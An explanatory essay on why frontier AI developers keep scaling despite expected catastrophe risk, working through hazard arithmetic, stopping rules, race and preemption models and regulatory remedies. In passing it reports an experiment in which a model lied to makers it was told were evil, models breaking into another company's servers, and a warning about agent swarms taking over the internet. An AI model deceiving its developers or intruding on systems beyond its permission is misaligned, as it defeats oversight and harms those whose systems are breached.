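# Why AI developers keep scaling despite the risks they expect, and when to apply safety measures

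## The decision developers face and the terms needed to analyse it

Frontier AI developers, also called labs, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Founders or chief executives of all four have said that the technology could end in catastrophe, including human extinction, yet all four companies continue to build it. Ordinary economics explains much of this decision. A company weighs what it earns by continuing against the danger and against what its rivals would do if it stopped.

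At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, both spoke favourably of slower AI progress, but neither company stopped. They shared a session that Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) dates to 20 January. Hassabis expected AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities in five to ten years, and Amodei expected it in perhaps one or two. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis says that a slightly slower pace than even his own forecast might be good, but that it would take some coordination. Amodei says he prefers Hassabis's timeline and wishes he had the five to ten years. When the moderator remarked that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement for both sides to slow would be very hard to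 enforce. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, an interviewer on another panel that week asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he said, "I think so."

Sources disagree about who said the most quoted line of the session, that a slower pace "would be better for the world". The Forum's machine-made transcript and the one in Gee (2026), in *Letters #314/315*, attribute it to Hassabis. Transformer attributes it to Amodei, as do the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in *Racing to Ruin*, who use the exchange as the starting point for a formal model of the race. The attribution matters little, since both men made the point in other words. But it is easy to wish for a slowdown that nobody can arrange. Amodei made a more definite claim, that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to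 China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out.

### What the leaders believe and what they say

Amodei gave his best-known estimate on 17 September 2025, when an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Musk has gone as high as 20 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In June 2025 he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it was not, he would like to be alive to see it happen. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes this remark. The essay is on the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI built with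 present methods would kill everyone. It also quotes DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg on the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

These figures do not measure the same thing. "Really badly" covers more than extinction, and Amodei attached no date. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave a more exact estimate in September 2026, putting the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports. None of these figures is quite the developer's private risk belief, which is the probability of catastrophe that it assigns to its own continuing, and which it needs to make its decision. A chief executive who puts the danger from the whole industry at 25 percent could believe that his own company's departure would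 lower it to 24 percent or raise it to 26.

Public risk estimates can also be higher or lower than private ones. A lab has a commercial reason to exaggerate, because saying that its product might end the world implies that the product is very powerful. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing of advanced models in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected new accusations that Anthropic was using frightening scenarios as marketing, or wanted strict rules that would lock in its own dominance. The suspicion had grown by September, when the company was weeks from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. But after Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman all endorsed a slowdown that month, shareholders began to sell, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*, which makes marketing a less likely motive.

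Jacob Coxon described the opposite bias. He resigned in September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. In his resignation post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. He is only one witness, and he left in protest. Hubinger, who stayed, agreed that the fear is sincere, but this doesn't confirm that executives tone it down in public.

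Yudkowsky and Soares guess on their site that many leaders accept the arguments in the abstract but don't anticipate the event the way people anticipate traffic before crossing a road. If so, a leader's estimate may be honest and still predict very little about what that leader will do, which would make these numbers harder to use in a calculation.

### Scaling and the four options

Developers continue to scale their models, which means making them more capable by giving them more computing power and more data. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that, surprisingly, relatively simple algorithms then get better at cognitive tasks across the board. Researchers call the measured patterns in this improvement scaling laws, and Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there is over a decade of evidence for them. Developers now also use computing power after training to improve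 results. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe "inference-time scaling", in which a finished model uses more computation to work through intermediate steps before it answers. They also note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data centre investment, a bet that computing power will continue to matter.

Scaling lets a company buy progress, so the company must choose how fast to do so. It can race, developing as fast as possible, or pace itself, holding capability growth to a speed that safety work can match. Altman used the word this way in September 2026, when he wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", though pacing does not mean stopping (quoted in The New Indian Express, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). In July, staff from several labs had signed a statement asking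 Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they did not want a pause.

A pause is a halt to capability development that the developer can reverse. Exit is leaving the race for good while keeping the income from models already built. It does not mean a sale of shares, as it would to an investor. Fudenberg and Koh analyse stopping in the sense of exit. A firm that stops continues to earn from its existing technology, although a rival that carries on may erode those earnings. They treat the decision as irreversible because rebuilding the teams and infrastructure could cost too much. This suggests that a pause can become an exit without anyone intending it, if it lasts long enough for the researchers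 to leave.

### The arithmetic of risk

To compare these options one needs a way of adding up danger over time. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose it is 1 percent a month. Over a year the cumulative hazard, which is simply the hazard added up, is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is a little less than that, because a catastrophe that has already happened in March cannot happen again in June. For a cumulative hazard H the formula is

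probability = 1 − e^(−H)

and with H = 0.12 it gives about 11 percent. Cumulative hazards add and probabilities do not. Ten years at the same 1 percent a month make H = 1.2 and a probability of about 70 percent, not 120. If the hazard never falls and nobody ever stops, the probability creeps up towards certainty.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to convert a probability like Amodei's into a monthly hazard. A probability of 25 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.29, which is roughly a quarter of a percent a month over ten years, or 1.2 percent a month over two. A board that hears "25 percent" should therefore first ask what period it covers. Hubinger's 10 percent in a decade works out at a little under 0.09 percent a month. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure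 over fifty years. Hubinger's estimate is about fifty thousand times higher per month.

Whether going slowly reduces danger depends on how the danger accumulates. Step risk accrues for every gain in capability, however fast or slowly the developer makes it. State risk accrues for every month a model of a given capability is in use. A painter on a tall ladder faces both kinds of risk. Each rung carries some chance of a slip, which is a step risk because he climbs the same number of rungs at any speed. Once he is up, a gust may blow the ladder over, and this is a state risk because the danger grows with every minute he stands there.

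Real incidents illustrate both state risk and step risk. Anthropic has disclosed that it blocked people who tried to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. Such attempts continue for as long as a model is available, so this is state risk. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models, including a more capable one it was still testing internally, had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. That danger came with the new capability, before any release, so it is closer to step risk.

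As an invented example, suppose that reaching some level of capability carries a total step hazard of 0.15, and that the models in use along the way add 0.005 a month. A developer that gets there in one year accumulates 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21, a probability of about 19 percent. A developer that takes three years accumulates 0.15 + 0.18 = 0.33, or about 28 percent. Taking longer therefore increases the risk unless safety work done in the extra two years offsets the increase. To break even, that work would have to cut the step hazard by four fifths, from 0.15 to 0.03.

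Fudenberg and Koh assume step risk only. In their model, the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, and it ends once every firm has stopped. This assumption makes a joint halt look more effective than it would be if much of the danger were state risk, which would continue for as long as customers kept using the existing models.

### Why they go on

Several explanations are possible, and they predict different conduct. If the leaders doubt the risk, or believe in it only in the thin way described above, an incident that made the danger vivid should change what they do. Alternatively, they may believe in the risk and expect returns large enough to justify taking it. In one interview, Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, then said that this left a 75 to 90 percent chance of everything going fine. A developer who reasons like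 that would continue even without a rival.

Fear of rivals is the explanation AI leaders offer most readily. Musk says he dragged his feet on AI until he realised that it was "happening whether I do it or not". In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Coxon says Anthropic's staff understand the stakes well but "are locked in a race to get there first". If fear of rivals is the reason, developers should slow down when their rivals verifiably do the same, and a developer that found reasons to decline such a slowdown would reveal that it had another motive.

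A developer may also intend to slow down later, when the danger is closer. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei asked for aviation-style testing of models now. He said much more aggressive measures might become necessary, perhaps relatively soon, but thought it wrong to get ahead of events. By mid-September he was saying that the industry needed to slow down, because a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. He had gone from deferring stronger measures to calling for a slowdown in about three months, at least in what he said. A developer who plans to slow down later should be able to say beforehand what will trigger the slowdown.

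The remaining explanation is that a developer thinks its presence makes the outcome safer.

### Whether a careful developer should be at the frontier

The case for "better us than others" assumes that somebody will scale these systems whatever any one company does. If a careful developer stays out, a less careful one takes its place, and the world develops the same capabilities with more danger at each stage. Amodei said in Paris in February 2025 that if Anthropic built too slowly, authoritarian countries could win, and if it built too fast, the risks of losing control could prevail. He has put the first concern more bluntly, saying that the "good guys" must have an even better model than the bad ones, according to a transcript from CEO Interviews. Building frontier models also lets a company look for problems in them. Anthropic tests each new model for help with biological weapons and shows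 the results to national security officials. In one of its experiments, researchers trained a model to have good values and then told it that its makers were secretly evil, after which it began to lie to them. Legislators also listen to leading companies. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and in 2026 it proposed that the government should be able to block the release of any developer's model that fails outside tests.

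Critics reply that a careful developer has less effect on the race than the race has on it. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, but within a few months he had concluded that no company could do this safely, given the competition and the race with China. The reporter who recounted this on the public broadcaster TPT added that he was not singling Anthropic out. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on their site that OpenAI's founders did not say "if we don't, China will" when it began, and that people who truly thought both outcomes horrible would at least raise the subject of a treaty. The complaint about a treaty dates from 2025 and has lost some force against Amodei, who published a plan in September 2026 for companies and governments to slow down. A subtler objection is that developers can influence what the public regards as reasonable. In *The Adolescence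 of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks, Amodei says he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei narrows the range of actions people will consider while his own company is committed to racing.

Every lab can make the argument about itself, and each one that acts on it gives the others another rival to fear. The argument therefore holds only for a developer that displaces a more reckless one instead of joining it, and that stays careful under pressure to keep up. Coxon's testimony is important evidence on the second condition, because he chose Anthropic for its caution and changed his mind after working there.

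## Working out where a developer without rivals would stop

A company developing frontier AI without rivals would have no competitive reason to hurry, but each gain in capability would both raise its income and carry some chance of a catastrophe that would end that income. Fudenberg and Koh work out where such a company would stop. They use that point as a lower bound on how far development goes with competition, because in their model adding a rival never makes development stop earlier.

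### The stopping rule

Let t be the company's capability, which rises by one unit per unit of time while the company keeps developing. At capability t, the company earns a profit of π per unit of time. One more unit of capability raises that profit by a proportion α. The hazard during development is λ, and the company discounts future money at a rate r.

If it stops now, it keeps earning π for ever, which is worth π/r today. Suppose that it goes on for a short time dt and then stops. It collects π × dt in the meantime. Its later profits are larger by the proportion α × dt, but the risk of losing them takes off λ × dt and the delay takes off r × dt. Altogether this is worth

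π dt + (π/r)(1 + α dt − λ dt − r dt) = (π/r)(1 + (α − λ) dt)

Going on pays if α is larger than λ. As capability grows, the hazard catches up with the proportional gain, and the company stops when

α(t) = λ(t)

The discount rate doesn't affect where the developer stops, because the income collected along the way exactly makes up for the delay. Short-termism therefore cannot explain why a lone developer takes risks. The size of the profits doesn't matter either, because earning ten times as much multiplies both the potential gain and the potential loss by ten.

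The rule assumes that the danger ends when development does. If a constant hazard h remained after stopping, the company could avoid only λ − h by stopping, so it would continue until λ − h reached α. A developer that thinks the models already in use will remain dangerous anyway therefore has less reason to stop building new ones.

### A worked example

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate their model with invented numbers, which also serve for a lone developer once the effect of a rival is taken out. Profit grows at a rate of 0.3 with capability, so each unit adds about 35 percent. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows as 0.2 × e^(0.4t). The company stops when

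0.3 = 0.2 × e^(0.4t), so t = ln(1.5)/0.4 ≈ 1.0

By then the cumulative hazard is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.4 = 0.25, which is a 22 percent chance of disaster. If the company survives, its profits are 36 percent higher. Multiplying 1.36 by the 78 percent chance of survival gives about 1.06, so the company has risked losing everything for an expected gain of 6 percent, before discounting. Each step was worth taking at the time, though the last ones added little net benefit.

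The result is very sensitive to what the developer believes about the hazard at the start:

| Believed starting hazard | Stops at t = | Chance of disaster, on its own belief | Chance of disaster if the true starting hazard is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 46% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 39% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 22% | 22% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the believed hazard makes the company stop at once, and halving it nearly triples how far the company scales. Perhaps surprisingly, the more optimistic developer accepts a larger chance of disaster even by its own estimate. Every developer that starts scaling stops at the same hazard, 0.3, but one that starts from a lower believed hazard scales further before reaching that point and accumulates more risk.

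To decide whether the company should stop today, a board needs to know the hazard of the next step and the proportion by which that step would raise profits. A figure like Amodei's 25 percent is not enough, because it is a total probability and so depends on how far the company means to go.

### What the developer leaves out

So far the company has counted only the loss of its own profits in a catastrophe, not the deaths of other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a typical market failure, and adds that companies have even less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. When several labs share the frontier, each also ignores what the others would lose. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each of N labs counts only one Nth of the hazard.

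A developer that counts only its own losses leaves out most of the expected harm. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion for some 340 million Americans. A company worth $2 trillion with a 1 percent risk of losing everything has an expected loss of $20 billion. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports his conclusion that it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI.

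But a developer leaves out other people's benefits too. Customers may gain much more from AI than they pay for it, and a fair comparison has to put both sides back in. This is what Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, does in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which asks how much existential risk is worth accepting for faster growth. In the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g and carries a hazard δ of killing everyone. Society should go on until

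v = g/δ

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a person, so v is now about 6.

The lone developer's rule is the same formula with v equal to 1, because all it can lose is its income. A society that puts v at 6 stops when the hazard reaches a sixth of the growth rate. If living standards in the worked example rose as fast as the company's profits, society would tolerate a hazard of at most 0.05. It would never have begun, because the hazard in the example starts at 0.2.

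### How much risk is worth taking for growth

Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, and he tries hazards of 1 and 2 percent a year, which he calls "completely made up". At 1 percent, growth divided by the hazard (g/δ) is 10, and society should keep using AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

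With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, so v rises slowly. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have faced a one in three chance of extinction. Economists often assume that extra income loses its value faster, which they describe with a higher coefficient of risk aversion, γ, than the logarithmic case's 1. With γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57 percent and a 4 percent risk. At a hazard of 2 percent, it should not start with either value of γ, because g/δ is only 5 and v is already 6. A developer whose profits grew at 10 percent would never stop at either hazard, because 10 percent exceeds both.

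Jones also considers a single gamble, in which everyone either dies at once or enjoys the faster growth from then on. These are the largest risks of extinction worth accepting:

| What AI brings if all goes well | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite income at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 percent growth, and lives of 200 years instead of 100 | 29% | 26.5% |

Infinite income hardly changes the answer, because the well-being that money can buy has an upper limit when γ is above 1. Longer lives change it a great deal, because the gain, like the loss from extinction, is in years of life, and its value does not shrink as people get richer. Anyone who would accept a 25 percent chance of extinction must therefore believe that well-being rises almost logarithmically with income, or expect AI to extend life enormously.

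Even these limits may be too generous. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and many people would disagree. He also leaves out safety research, and notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can be lowered no further. On the other hand, Jones observes that people on low incomes have more to gain from growth and would accept larger gambles than the rich, so no single value of v fits everyone.

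### Would the owners stop to save themselves?

One counterargument to the gloomy picture of AI companies starts from the fact that their owners would die in the catastrophe too. Suppose Google DeepMind is about to train a model and convinces the board of its parent company, Alphabet, that the model will almost certainly kill everyone. The directors want to live, and they have a profitable business without the model, so they would surely cancel the project whatever anyone else was doing.

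The stopping rule suggests that a diversified owner should be more cautious than a company that sells only AI. If half of a company's profit comes from other products, a unit of capability that raises AI profits by 0.3 raises total profit by only 0.15, but a catastrophe would still wipe out all of the company's profit. With a starting hazard of 0.2, such a company would not begin scaling.

Jones's formula suggests that the owners need not be close to certain of catastrophe to have reason to stop. For someone who spends a hundred times the American average, v is about 10.6 with logarithmic utility and about 700 with γ = 2. To make their own consumption grow by 10 percent a year, they should accept a yearly hazard of at most 0.94 percent in the first case and 0.014 percent in the second. Hubinger's 10 percent in a decade comes to just over 1 percent a year, which is above both limits, so a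 very rich owner who believed that estimate and wanted only to consume more ought to stop.

Such owners have not stopped, which suggests that they doubt the risk, want something other than consumption (a much longer life, for instance), or think that stopping would not save them. Only the last reason depends on there being a rival. The boardroom story assumes that every director holds the same belief, with near certainty, before the training run begins. Real evidence is likely to be partial and disputed, and a board can go on in good conscience if one adviser puts the risk at "perhaps 10 percent" and another calls it "nonsense".

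### When developers disagree about the risk

When several companies can build the technology, the least worried one determines the risk for everyone, even if they don't compete for profit. Suppose three companies believe the starting hazard is 0.2 and stop at t = 1.0, while a fourth believes it is 0.1 and continues to t = 2.7. If the majority is right, the fourth company raises everyone's chance of disaster from 22 to 63 percent.

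Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this happens even when everyone means well. In their model, N people can each launch some project, and each launches it only if they judge it good for the world. Their judgments contain random errors. If each has a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that somebody launches it is

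1 − (1 − p)^N

When the project's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, p is 16 percent. With four people, the chance of a launch is about 50 percent. The calculation assumes independent errors, which is doubtful for AI companies that read the same research and hire each other's staff. Shared errors weaken the curse but also make it more likely that everyone is wrong together.

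Selection may make the problem worse. Bostrom and colleagues note that some agents are unable to carry out a project only because they judged it bad and so never acquired the means. Most people who thought AI too dangerous to build did not found AI companies, so even a vote among the leading labs would leave them out. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists overconfident, optimistic founders among the industry's distortions.

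One remedy is for each agent to ask what the project would be worth if the agent's own estimate were the highest, since its decision makes a difference only in that case. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, two agents should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four agents only on an estimate above 1. Another remedy is to leave the decision to the group, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following February could agree on guidelines. But the curse also works in reverse when a project needs everyone's consent, so a single unusually confident company can spoil a joint pause.

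Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, since mavericks began much of what people now call progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on that concession. The objection is good for most of science but weaker for extinction risks, because the historical record contains only the mistakes that humanity survived.

A Pigouvian tax, the usual remedy for harm to others, charges a company for the damage it does, but it may not restrain an optimistic developer. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that considers at most its own exposure to the harm, while a regulator considers everyone's. If both hold the same beliefs, a tax equal to the actual damage leads the developer to choose what the regulator would. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little tax, and one that believes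 there will be no harm expects to pay none, so it releases the product however heavily damage is taxed.

The government could instead charge developers in advance, based on the harm the government itself expects and adjusted for the developer's optimism. This works if the government can observe what the developer believes. Otherwise developers will pretend to be more pessimistic than they are, because pessimists pay less. If the government sets a single tax rate for the average developer, some developers will test on too many people and others on too few. Guerreiro and colleagues find that limiting the number of users during testing, then approving or withdrawing the product, achieves the best outcome without anyone needing to know the developer's private beliefs.

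Taxes on actual damage also work less well when the harm is very large, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Any damage beyond that point costs it nothing extra, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to collect the tax.

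## Adding a rival to the calculation

A lone developer stops scaling when one more step would add more to the hazard than to its profits. A rival changes this calculation because it makes being ahead valuable in itself and can keep creating danger after the developer stops.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave the first formal account of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing. When e is 0, they do not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for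 them as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety a little is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so less often suffers from its own carelessness, while cutting a corner helps its chances as much as before. A high μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners, which makes the race safer.

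With an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the formulas for the chance of disaster give:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. With two teams, halving the enmity between them lowers the risk of disaster from 33 to 19 percent when each knows only its own capability, and from 42 to 23 percent when each also knows the other's.

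The danger of public knowledge depends on the extreme assumption that the smallest lead decides the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), finds that when luck plays a larger part, it is often safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, because teams that find themselves far apart compete less hard.

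Adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. But the risk rises with the number of firms in a newer model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). The model divides a fixed pool of resources among firms that can use them for speed or safety, and with more firms, more of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across the board) has a negative expected value for them.

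In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety once. No team can watch the others and respond, or stop halfway, so the model cannot show when a developer would pause.

### How far two rivals go

Fudenberg and Koh model two developers that respond to each other. Both advance at the same speed, each sees immediately when the other stops, and the hazard depends on whichever is further ahead. In every equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither developer would want to change on its own, the frontier ends up between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is where a developer would stop if its rival had never advanced at all. The ceiling is where a developer level with its rival would stop if it wrongly believed that the rival would advance no further. This is the most optimistic belief possible, because a rival that kept advancing would reduce the developer's profits.

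No developer passes the ceiling, whether or not its rival has already stopped. If the rival has stopped, the developer is right to believe that its rival is frozen, so it stops as soon as it reaches the ceiling. If both are still going when they reach the ceiling, each knows that the other will see it stop and then stop too. Stopping therefore ends the danger and loses no ground. By continuing, a developer could gain at most what it would gain against a frozen rival, and at the ceiling even that is not worth the hazard, so both stop. This reasoning fails if a rival learns of the stop late or might never stop.

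The two developers won't both stop below the floor. If one stops first, the other will carry on alone, because each further step still raises its profits by a larger proportion than the hazard reduces them. (Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a developer's own progress.) Nor will they stop at the same time, because each would rather wait a moment, see the other stop and then pull ahead.

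### The worked example with a contest

In the earlier example, profit grew at a rate of 0.3 with capability, the hazard was 0.2 × e^(0.4t), and the lone developer stopped at t = 1.0. Now let two developers divide the market according to how far apart they are. Fudenberg and Koh give developer 1 the share

e^(γx₁) / (e^(γx₁) + e^(γx₂))

where x₁ and x₂ are the two capabilities and γ is the sensitivity of the contest. With a sensitivity of 1, a developer that is one unit ahead has 73 percent of the market.

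For a developer level with its rival, the contest adds γ/2 to the proportional gain from scaling, which makes it 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The ceiling is where the hazard reaches the same value:

0.8 = 0.2 × e^(0.4t), so t = ln(4)/0.4 ≈ 3.5

By then the cumulative hazard is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.4 = 1.5, which means a 78 percent chance of disaster, compared with 22 percent for the lone developer. The floor is the solution to 0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1) = 0.2 × e^(0.4t), which is about 1.9. It is higher than the lone developer's 1.0 because even a rival that never scales starts with half the market, and the developer can win those customers by scaling.

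In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for a sensitivity of 1, both developers scale to the ceiling and stop together. If they survive, each earns 2.8 times its starting profit, but the chance of survival is only 22 percent. Each developer's expected profit is therefore 0.63 times its starting profit, a loss of 37 percent before discounting. If both had stopped at 1.0, each would have had an expected gain of 6 percent, the same as the lone developer. That is also the best common stopping point for the pair, because the contest only moves customers between them and leaves their combined income unchanged.

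The result depends heavily on the sensitivity of the contest:

| Sensitivity | Floor | Chance of disaster by the floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 22% | 1.0 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 45% | 2.5 | 58% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 44% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 36% | 4.7 | 94% |

At a sensitivity of 0, the developers split the market equally whatever they do, and they stop where a lone developer would. A rival is therefore harmless in this model unless profits depend on being ahead. When the sensitivity is very high, the floor falls again, because a developer far ahead of a rival stuck at the start already has nearly all the customers. Above a sensitivity of about 1.8, one developer stops early in the computed equilibrium and the other continues alone for a while, so the frontier ends below the ceiling.

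The argument for the ceiling also works with more than two developers. If four evenly matched developers divide the market by the same formula, competition adds 0.75 to the gain from scaling instead of 0.5, which raises the ceiling to about 4.1 and the chance of disaster to 88 percent.

### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, a type of coordination game, each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races.

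Both situations occur in the worked example as the hazard rises. Below 0.3, both developers gain by going on, so they have no reason to agree to stop. Between 0.3 and 0.8, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would gain by stopping together but either would carry on if the other stopped. Above 0.8, each would stop if the other did, so the only remaining problem is coordination.

The August 2026 post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, finds a similar threshold with simpler arithmetic. Let winning be worth W, let doom cost D, and let q be the probability that whoever builds superintelligence causes doom. Against a rival that has paused, building pays on average only if

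(1 − q)W > qD, that is, if q < W/(W + D)

The threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, neither side wants to build as long as the other holds back. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, because a developer whose rival has paused cannot lose.

Whether a leader would match a rival's pause depends on what that leader counts as a loss. Someone who puts the danger at 25 percent, as Amodei did, should want to pause too if doom is more than three times as bad as winning is good, and human extinction seems easily that bad. But a company that counts only its own money, and expects winning to quadruple its value, can gain three times what it can lose. It would keep scaling after a rival paused unless the danger reached 75 percent.

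The post also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause doom. If a loser's AI could cause it too, then at high enough levels of risk each side would prefer to stop even if the other continued.

The kind of game determines what an agreement needs. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would break the agreement even if it were certain that the other would keep it, so the agreement needs penalties or some other change to what each side gains by racing. In a coordination game, an agreement holds without penalties once each side is confident that the other will comply, and the hard part is verification. When Amodei objected at Davos that an agreement would be very hard to enforce, he described the difficulty of a prisoner's dilemma. Hassabis's willingness to back a pause if everyone joined fits a coordination game better.

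But it would be a mistake to wait until stopping together becomes self-enforcing. In the worked example, that happens only at the ceiling, and the chance of disaster on the way there is 78 percent. An agreement to stop at 1.0, where it would benefit the developers most, would need enforcement.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about rivals that are ready to deploy AGI. He starts from real-options theory, which puts a value on being able to postpone an investment. He argues that a larger possible loss, ordinarily a reason to wait, stops being one when the loss would fall on everyone.

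Let p be the probability that the AI is safe, V the prize, D the cost of catastrophe to each side, I the cost of deploying and S the share of the prize that goes to the follower. The two sides can expect:

leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

A developer's loss from a catastrophe is the same whether it leads or follows, so the loss cancels out when the developer compares the two. The difference between them is then (1 − 2S)pV − I, and the developer deploys whenever this is positive.

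Suppose that the prize is worth 100, the chance of safety is 80 percent, the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the cost of deploying is 10, and the follower gets none of the prize. The leader expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower expects −200. Leading has a large expected loss, but it is still better than following by 70. If the loss from a catastrophe were ten times as large, the difference would still be 70.

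A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to deploy. Tan calls this extra incentive a saviour premium. It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two AIs' chances of being safe. If the rival's AI had only a 70 percent chance of being safe, the premium would be 100, and the developer would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. This is the argument that it is better for a careful developer to get there first, and in Tan's model the argument grows stronger as the catastrophe gets worse.

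How much of this depends on the winner taking everything? Less than one might expect. If the follower received 30 percent of the prize in the example, deploying first would still be better by 22. The follower's share must reach about 44 percent before the developer holds back. Tan also derives the share that rules out deployment at an expected loss for a prize of any size:

S* = (1 − p)D / (I + 2(1 − p)D)

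The required share here is 49 percent, almost an equal split. It is this high because deploying costs little compared with the prize, which is a plausible assumption for a developer that has already paid to train its model.

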